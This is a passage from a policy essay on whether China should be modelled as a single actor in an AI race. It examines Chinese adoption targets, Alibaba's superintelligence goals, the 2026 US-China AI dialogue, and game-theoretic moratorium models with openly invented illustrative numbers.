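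The AI Plus policy fits the emphasis on adoption better than it fits a race to AGI. Its targets are for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to exceed 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A government organising a race to AGI would more naturally set targets for the size of its largest computing clusters or the abilities of its best model. But the policy also calls for faster development of large AI models for scientific research, so it does not leave out frontier development.

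Johnson replies that adoption and frontier research support each other, since adoption brings in money and political support, and breakthroughs give China its own technology. That is plausible, so a policy on adoption cannot prove that leaders are indifferent to AGI. But the argument also makes Johnson's theory hard to test, because if spending on chatbots for factories counts as part of the AGI effort, almost any AI policy would confirm that the effort exists.

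Anyone applying a race model to China also needs to know whether it emphasises adoption by choice or for lack of chips. If Beijing prefers adoption, its payoffs differ from those in the models. If it lacks the chips to compete at the frontier, it has the payoffs of a racer that is behind, and it might speed up once Chinese factories produce enough chips. Beijing's decision to hold back H200s counts against the simplest version of the chip-shortage explanation.

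Graylin rejects the idea of a Chinese monolith, but his game theory still treats China as a single player. He compares the two countries to hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. He says the United States is chasing the stag of superintelligence by itself, while China collects hares by spreading AI through its economy. In the standard version of this game, a lone stag hunter catches nothing. Supporters of a race would reject the comparison because they believe that the first country to build superintelligence would gain an enormous advantage on its own. Graylin and these supporters disagree about the payoffs, and dividing China into more players would not settle that disagreement.

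### What Alibaba's roadmap shows

Some Chinese companies say they want superintelligence. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud computing conference that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. In his roadmap, AI first learns from people, then acts on their behalf, and finally improves itself until it surpasses them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) lists Alibaba and Meta as established companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence.

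Johnson treats Wu's words as a sign that the party-state now regards AGI as attainable and necessary. But Wu was speaking for Alibaba, which sells cloud computing, and predicting that AI will need far more computing power also promotes its business. Alibaba's shares rose about 9 percent that day.

Alibaba's budget was also modest by American standards. It planned to invest $53 billion over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year. Graylin puts American technology companies' spending on AI at more than $800 billion a year. Alibaba's annual budget would be about 2 percent of that, although the American figure covers many companies.

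The roadmap is still useful evidence about the state's attitude. After the fines and the cancelled share sale of 2020 and 2021, Alibaba's managers are very unlikely to have announced a goal they thought the Party opposed. Beijing therefore seems willing to let a major company pursue superintelligence, perhaps because it approves or because it doubts the company will succeed. If Chinese leaders later wanted a moratorium, they would have to stop a private plan they had allowed to grow, even if they had never adopted its goal themselves.

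### Would the public favour speed or caution?

Surveys find that people in China are unusually positive about AI. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. In a survey published by the communications firm Edelman in 2025, 72 percent of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32 percent in the United States.

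These figures probably overstate Chinese enthusiasm. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban, better educated and richer than the population as a whole. Foreign pollsters must work through licensed Chinese firms, which have reason to avoid awkward questions. Respondents may also hide their opinions.

Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how much people hide their views. They give each respondent a list of statements and ask only how many are true for that person. Half the respondents, chosen at random, get a list with one extra, sensitive statement. If the average answer is 2.0 for the short list and 2.6 for the long one, about 60 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody has revealed their own view. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*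 (2024) that more than 90 percent of respondents said they supported the Party when asked directly. In list experiments, estimated support was between 50 and 70 percent.

The gap is probably smaller for AI, because criticising a chatbot is less dangerous than criticising the Party. Even if insincere answers accounted for 20 points of the Ipsos figure, Chinese respondents would still be much more positive than Americans.

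But both surveys were about AI in general. Someone who likes a translation app may have no opinion about superintelligence, so the results don't show how much harm people in China would expect from losing control of superintelligence. The surveys also predate the State Council's October 2026 guidelines on AI and jobs, and opinion may have changed as people began to worry about work.

On this evidence, the Chinese public mostly wants faster adoption of AI, but also protection from particular harms such as deepfakes and dangerous delivery deadlines. These complaints concern how companies use AI, and need not lead anyone to oppose training a more powerful model. Chinese leaders therefore seem to have more freedom over frontier AI development than over delivery apps, whether they want to race or to stop.

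### The 2026 talks with Washington

Negotiations with the United States test more directly whether China can present a single position. On 20 September 2026, Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation at economic and trade talks in New York with the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. The two sides also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations.

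Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the two governments agreed to establish a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) said the next round would be in November. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) pointed out that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) said it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

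Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no such agreement. Bessent's claim is plausible, since Xi and President Biden had agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

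| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to call it "super intelligence" | Still "artificial intelligence" |
| Next round of the dialogue | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Human control | Humans must take part in military decisions | AI in general must always remain under human control |

The difference in names matters because "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi had discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without defining it. They could have been talking about chatbots or about machines far more capable than people. The same article reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", which Xinhua's account also leaves out.

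These discrepancies are evidence about how much the two governments agreed, but they do not show that China was divided. To find division, an analyst would have to compare statements from different Chinese bodies, and their public statements were consistent. At the White House in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi had already called for AI to remain under human control, and he repeated the point in Shenzhen. The State Council's description of the dialogue and the incident channel, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), agrees with Xinhua's.

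The American side sounded less united. Bessent had worked on the incident channel before the summit, while the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. Trump told the Shenzhen meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent also had to play down differences he had aired with the commerce secretary over chip restrictions. Censorship may explain part of the contrast, since Chinese officials rarely voice disagreement on social media.

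### Who would carry out a promise?

China's choice of negotiators suggests that its leadership can authorize one person to talk about AI. He Lifeng is a member of the Politburo and a long-standing associate of Xi. But his job is economic policy, and the public accounts of the New York talks do not mention the CAC, which oversees the registration and testing of models, or the MIIT. A Foreign Ministry official had led the Chinese side at a meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The simpler explanation for the move to the trade talks is that Washington had put its treasury secretary in charge and Beijing chose his usual counterpart, though the move may instead reflect rivalry among Chinese agencies.

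Military matters were handled separately. China's Foreign Ministry said China and the US would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Xi chairs both the Politburo and the commission that commands the armed forces, so he could commit the military to keeping humans in charge of its AI. But without a written text, outsiders cannot tell whether he has done so or what his generals would have to change.

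The incident channel would test Chinese unity much more than a joint statement does. Suppose a model at a company in Hangzhou started attacking foreign computers. The company would have to tell a regulator, who would have to tell the leadership, who would have to decide to tell Washington. If each step had an 80 percent chance of happening promptly, Washington would get a prompt warning only about half the time. A company or local official might hide the problem in the hope of fixing it first, and China would then break its promise without its leaders having chosen to. The same could happen in the United States.

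China therefore looks most like a single actor in its diplomacy and its control of imported chips, where a few officials can approve or block each step. It looks least like one in building and spreading AI, where companies compete for customers, provinces try to attract companies, and neither needs a national AGI plan to keep going. The aims of its top leaders fall between these two, because they plainly want China to be strong in AI, but the public record does not show that they have decided to race for AGI or superintelligence. Military AI may be as unified as diplomacy, since Xi commands the armed forces directly, but outsiders have the least evidence about it.

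## Whether including domestic actors changes the strategic advice

An American strategist could accept that China is divided over AI and still give the same advice. Details of Chinese politics are useful only if they change a recommendation, such as whether to offer a pause, what to inspect or which chips to sell. One way to test whether they do is to add some domestic politics to the moratorium model and see whether its results change.

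The two illustrations below keep Roussel and colleagues' equations and their values for two evenly matched states (W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1). The numbers for domestic politics are invented, because nobody has measured them.

### Illustration 1: two groups in Beijing

Suppose Chinese leaders weigh the views of two groups that disagree only about C, the harm from losing control of superintelligence compared with the value of a safe win. A cautious group puts C at 3 and a growth-minded group puts it at 0.5. If the cautious group has a share w of the influence, the government acts as if

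C = 3w + 0.5(1 − w) = 0.5 + 2.5w

At parity, a state matches its rival's pause once C reaches about 1.59. China therefore matches a pause when 0.5 + 2.5w is at least 1.59, so w must be at least 0.44. The cautious group can prevail without a majority because its estimate is further above the threshold than the other group's is below it.

If the United States races, China's C must reach 8.86 for China to pause. Even if the cautious group had all the influence, it could raise C only to 3. American support for Chinese moderates would achieve nothing in this example unless the United States was also prepared to pause.

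The share of influence the cautious group needs depends heavily on the inputs. If the group puts C at 2 instead of 3, it needs 73 percent. With the original numbers but twice the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, it needs 10 percent. An analyst might therefore learn more about China's likely choice from AI researchers than from China specialists.

A cautious group of some kind does exist in China. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association as pivotal for China's governance of the most advanced AI, but facing substantial challenges at home. According to Asia Society, the association is a network of existing institutions backed by senior figures such as the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who has signed joint statements with Western scientists on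 red lines for AI. None of its leading figures has formal authority to negotiate. This is decent evidence only that some well-connected people in China worry about losing control of AI.

A single Chinese player with C set at 1.6 would behave the same way, but the version with domestic groups shows how China's choice might change. If the cautious group's share fell from 50 to 40 percent, C would fall from 1.75 to 1.5, and China would stop matching an American pause.

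### Illustration 2: a pause that might not hold

Suppose that Chinese leaders agree to a pause and intend to keep it, but that companies and local governments comply only with probability q. If they don't comply, China in effect races. The American government has to choose before it knows which will happen. If it puts C at 3, its payoffs are as follows.

| | Chinese pause holds | Chinese pause fails |
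|---|---|---|
| United States pauses | 0.500 | −0.185 |
| United States races | 0.327 | −0.025 |

By pausing, the United States gains 0.173 if the Chinese pause holds and loses 0.160 if it fails. The United States should pause if 0.173q is at least 0.160(1 − q), so q must be at least 0.48. If the American government puts C at 2, the gain shrinks to 0.050 and the loss rises to 0.188, so q must be at least 0.79.

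The figure is the same for a planner who doubts China's sincerity, but the two doubts require different remedies. A threat of retaliation might stop Chinese leaders from cheating, but it cannot help them control a company that is hiding a training run from them.

The two doubts also compound. Suppose an American planner thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Chinese leaders mean their promise, which is enough to justify a pause when C is 2. If the planner also thinks that sincere leaders would have only an 80 percent chance of enforcing the promise, the overall chance that it is kept falls to 72 percent. Racing then becomes the better choice, so in this case considering domestic politics makes the advice more hawkish.

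The illustration exaggerates the danger by treating any breach of the pause as a full national race. If one provincial laboratory broke the pause, China's chance of winning would rise far less than if Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek all did.

### What inspectors would look for

Katzke and Futerman are fairly optimistic about verification because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and they say verification has worked in the past under those conditions. This reasoning fits a secret government project, but it fits less well if the likeliest violator is a company like Alibaba, which trains its own models and also sells cloud computing. Such a company could break a pause in a data centre that was mostly doing ordinary work for its customers.

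Inspection also makes it less risky to trust a government with imperfect control. If inspectors have an even chance of discovering a failed Chinese pause early enough for the United States to resume racing without losing ground, the expected loss from a failure halves. The q that the United States needs then falls from 0.79 to 0.65 if its C is 2, and from 0.48 to 0.32 if its C is 3. Chinese leaders might want the inspectors' findings too. Officials in Shaanxi misled Xi for years about illegal villas, and outside inspectors of data centres could tell Beijing things that its own officials would not.

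Someone in China would still have to let the inspectors in. Asia Society warns that the ministries of foreign affairs and commerce can take part in talks but lack the authority to align the military, security, industrial and planning agencies. It also describes an existing dispute over access to models. Chinese researchers say that nobody can properly assess a model's safety without access, and people in Washington can easily interpret this as a demand for sensitive American technology. A strategist who took these divisions seriously would ask early which agency could open a data centre to inspectors, and would want that agency in the talks.

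What counts as a violation depends on who the players are. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, when restraint works, the leader slows down and a firm that has fallen behind keeps racing until it catches up. If the real players are companies, a Chinese laboratory working at full speed may be consistent with restraint, even though it would look like cheating under a treaty between two states.

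### Bargaining with a divided government

Division also affects the terms of a deal. If a growth-minded group in Beijing gained a veto, China's win-set (the deals it could get accepted at home) would shrink. China might then get better terms, for example a deal that let the United States keep less of its lead, or there might be no deal.

Chinese negotiators therefore have reason to exaggerate domestic opposition, and Americans who have read a great deal about Chinese factions may be easier to convince. But this tactic is less credible from Beijing than from an American president, who can point to a Senate that might publicly reject a treaty. China has no comparable vote, and everyone knows that Xi can overrule his ministries. The more evidence there is of central control, the harder it is for Beijing to claim credibly that domestic opposition prevents it from making concessions.

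A dispute over *AI 2040: Plan A* shows how narrow the range of possible deals might be. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project presented this plan for the United States and China to slow AI development together in a podcast episode by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the blogger Dave Friedman objects that the plan would attract Beijing by giving China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Friedman concludes that verification cannot make a deal possible if one side finds the division of benefits unacceptable.

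Others have made similar points about the 2026 summits. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, NCAFP (2026), an American foreign policy organisation, expected no major deal, partly because large concessions were seen as politically and strategically damaging. After the visit, Ma (2026) argued in *Trump and Xi Are Angling for Three Years of Stability* that each leader's political strength at home would limit how effective their personal diplomacy could be.

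Domestic division can also make a deal possible, as it did at the 1978 Bonn summit. Chinese AI companies want American chips, so an offer of chips in return for safety commitments would have supporters in China. But the dispute over Nvidia's H200s suggests that Beijing might turn down an offer its companies would welcome.

### Forecasting Chinese rules

Studying domestic actors is most clearly useful for predicting regulation. Sheehan and Du advise foreign analysts to follow influential Chinese media, academics and public debate as well as official documents. The *Renwu* article on delivery riders appeared more than ten months before the first guidance on delivery algorithms, so an analyst who noticed the outcry over it would have had months of warning.

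That example benefits from hindsight, because most outcries do not lead to rules. If China had 30 large outcries over technology in a year and three led to national regulations, an analyst who predicted a regulation after every outcry would be wrong nine times out of ten. The method probably works better for predicting what a rule will contain once officials have signalled that one is coming. Someone who had read *Renwu* before the Central Committee called for measures on recommendation algorithms might have guessed that the measures would cover workers. Sheehan and Du themselves say that official documents remain the most reliable signals.

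The method is less promising for superintelligence, because there has been no comparable public outcry about it and much of the discussion is private. Asia Society thinks the key question is which officials can explain frontier AI to Xi and influence how he judges its risks. Some of these officials rarely meet foreigners, and reading magazines and academic papers would not reveal much about those conversations.

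### Would American regulation hand China victory?

Opponents of AI regulation in the United States often argue that it would let China win. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. A campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

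Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it assumes that a lead gained through faster development will last, that regulation slows development considerably, and that the extra speed does more for national security than the safeguards would have done. He rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. But a small gap can also support the argument he rejects, since a country that is barely ahead can lose its lead by slowing down slightly.

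Analysts who treat China as a single actor also tacitly assume that it will not restrain its own companies while America restrains its own. But China already regulates its AI companies. Its registration system holds up new models for months, although it delays their release more than their training, and Beijing has relaxed its rules when growth was weak.

If regulation slowed American companies, Chinese leaders might feel secure enough to tighten rules in China, as they did between 2020 and 2022. This is speculative, because Chinese policy has swung only a few times and economic growth also helped cause the swings. But the opposite prediction, that China would use any American delay to speed up, is no better supported by past events.

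Race rhetoric may also affect Chinese politics. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan made it very hard for people in China to advocate safety guardrails. If so, the plan reduced w in the first illustration. One participant's remark is weak evidence of that, but the United States would lose little by avoiding such language.

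The moratorium model cannot settle the argument about regulation because it allows only a full pause or a race, and requiring a company to report its safety tests is neither. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third option, in which a state keeps developing AI but puts more effort into safety. Most regulation that governments are debating would fall under this third option.

### Which chips to sell

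Supporters of export controls want to widen America's lead in computing power, which is part of the capability gap in the model. If the gap grew from 0 to 0.2, China's C would have to reach 3.56 before China matched an American pause. The cautious group in the first illustration could not raise C that high even if it had all the influence in Beijing. Once the gap exceeded about 0.12, the balance of influence between the two groups would no longer affect whether China matched the pause.

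A good reply to this is that a large lead lets the leader slow down without trusting anyone. With a gap of 0.2, the United States would want to pause once its own C reached 1.35, whatever China did, so it would no longer need to know q. But China would then race alone, with a 38 percent chance of winning, and the overall risk of catastrophe would be about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both countries race and zero if both pause.

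Controls may also change who has influence in Beijing, since they strengthen the case of officials and chipmakers who want self-sufficiency. Outsiders find it hard to tell such domestic motives from a reaction to American policy. In January 2026 the United States required a share of the revenue from certain chip sales and required the chips to pass through America for testing. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai says these terms increased Chinese fears of tampering, and accuses American officials of blaming reluctant Chinese buyers for a problem the terms had helped cause. A Chinese state university has reasons to blame Washington, but the fear of tampering is a plausible motive. If that fear affects Beijing's decision, different terms might change it.

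A policy aimed at one country must also deal with many private traders. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for stopping chip smuggling, points out that export controls govern sales but do not check where chips end up. It cites an estimate that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. In October 2026, American authorities arrested the owner of a California server company. The indictment alleges that the company used false paperwork to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. A model with two national players leaves out private smugglers, but export controls cannot work unless someone catches them.

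### Simulations with more players

A few researchers have begun to put domestic actors into simulations and race models. *GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to play the organisations and groups that a policy affects. One case study covers the American chip export controls of October 2022. Its 13 players, each with a profile based on public records, include China's government, chipmakers, AI laboratories and public.

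The players first spent ten rounds trying to persuade one another. Their preferences followed their interests more than their nationality. Companies on both sides wanted looser controls, while the American government and Congress wanted to expand them. The simulated Chinese government preferred to keep the controls, because they justified its drive for self-reliance. Players changed position in only 1 of 370 moves with one language model and 13 of 390 with another.

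The researchers then let the players make joint commitments, such as shared funds and factories. The players formed 77 coalitions, and none included both an American and a Chinese member. When the researchers required every player to propose a deal with a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions had members from both countries. The resulting deals included a verified category of less powerful chips that companies could trade, and market access in return for an end to retaliation. None covered the most advanced technology.

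A two-player model would have predicted the two blocs but left out the interest that companies on both sides shared. The simulation suggests that shared commercial interests do not produce agreements unless someone pushes the parties together. This is weak evidence about real governments, because the language models learned from a lot of text that describes the world as an American bloc and a Chinese one, and they may have reproduced that picture.

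Le and colleagues also tested whether splitting up the actors improves forecasts. They asked language models which groups would gain or lose from 153 policies. With GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, a single analysis of each policy scored 0.77, where 1 is perfect. When separate agents each judged only the effect on themselves, the score fell to 0.65, and letting them confer did not help. The single analysis still considered every group, so the result does not support the single-actor assumption. It suggests that one analyst who considers all the actors together may do better than several analysts who each play one actor.

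*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) models AI laboratories within national blocs and proposes a remedy that relies on a voluntary regulator. According to the paper, government AI programmes could bypass the regulator, and state pressure or money might lead laboratories to ignore it. Analysts who add companies to a race model therefore still need to predict what governments will do.

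### Reasons to keep the simpler model

Outsiders may never learn enough about Chinese politics to use it in time. Suppose the best available estimate is that the cautious group has between 20 and 70 percent of the influence. China's C then lies between 1.0 and 2.25, a range that includes the threshold, so even after a lot of research on Beijing, an analyst could not tell whether China would match a pause. An analyst who used the simpler model and was unsure of C would reach the same conclusion.

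Including domestic actors can also lead to wishful thinking. Someone who wants an agreement with China will be tempted to believe that it has a cautious group that needs only a little encouragement, and Chinese secrecy makes this belief hard to disprove. In 1985 and 1986, Reagan administration officials secretly sold missiles to Iran, partly in the hope of strengthening moderates there. When Xi took power in 2012, some Western commentators expected him to be a reformer.

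The same secrecy also lets people imagine a Chinese project that may not exist. Transformer recounts a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars in government funding. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. An analyst who uses the simpler model and sets a single value for China's C can therefore be just as biased by wishful or self-interested claims as one who estimates w.

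A more serious objection is that domestic detail often doesn't change the best response. At parity, q matters only if the American government puts C between 1.59 and 8.86. The government should race if C is lower and pause if C is higher, whatever China does. A strategist should first check whether any plausible value of q or w would change the decision, and study Chinese politics closely only if so.

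### Opening up only one country

American and Chinese promises can both fail, but an analyst who includes factions in China and not in the United States will doubt only China's. The 0.44 in the first illustration is calculated on the assumption that an American pause is certain to hold. If the pause might collapse, the cautious group in Beijing needs more influence to get China to join.

| Chance that the American pause holds | C at which China joins | Influence the cautious group needs |
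|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.59 | 44% |
| 90% | 1.77 | 51% |
| 75% | 2.09 | 64% |
| 50% | 2.92 | 97% |

Chinese planners have good reasons to doubt that an American pause would last. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* says that Washington moved from AI governance to deregulation within the year 2025. According to Asia Society, the channel for AI talks that the two governments opened in Geneva in 2024 did not continue under the next president. In April 2026 the White House removed the new head of the government's main centre for testing AI models after four days in the job. American companies also disagree about chip sales to China. Anthropic has supported strict limits, while Nvidia has called them misguided.

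Some people in Beijing may be mistaking the United States for a single actor, as Americans do with China. Asia Society says that when American AI companies work closely with their government, this can reinforce a Chinese belief that the laboratories are becoming part of the national-security state. A Chinese planner who believed this would see each new OpenAI or Anthropic model as a move by Washington, and might advise Beijing to respond even though no one in the American government had decided to release the model.
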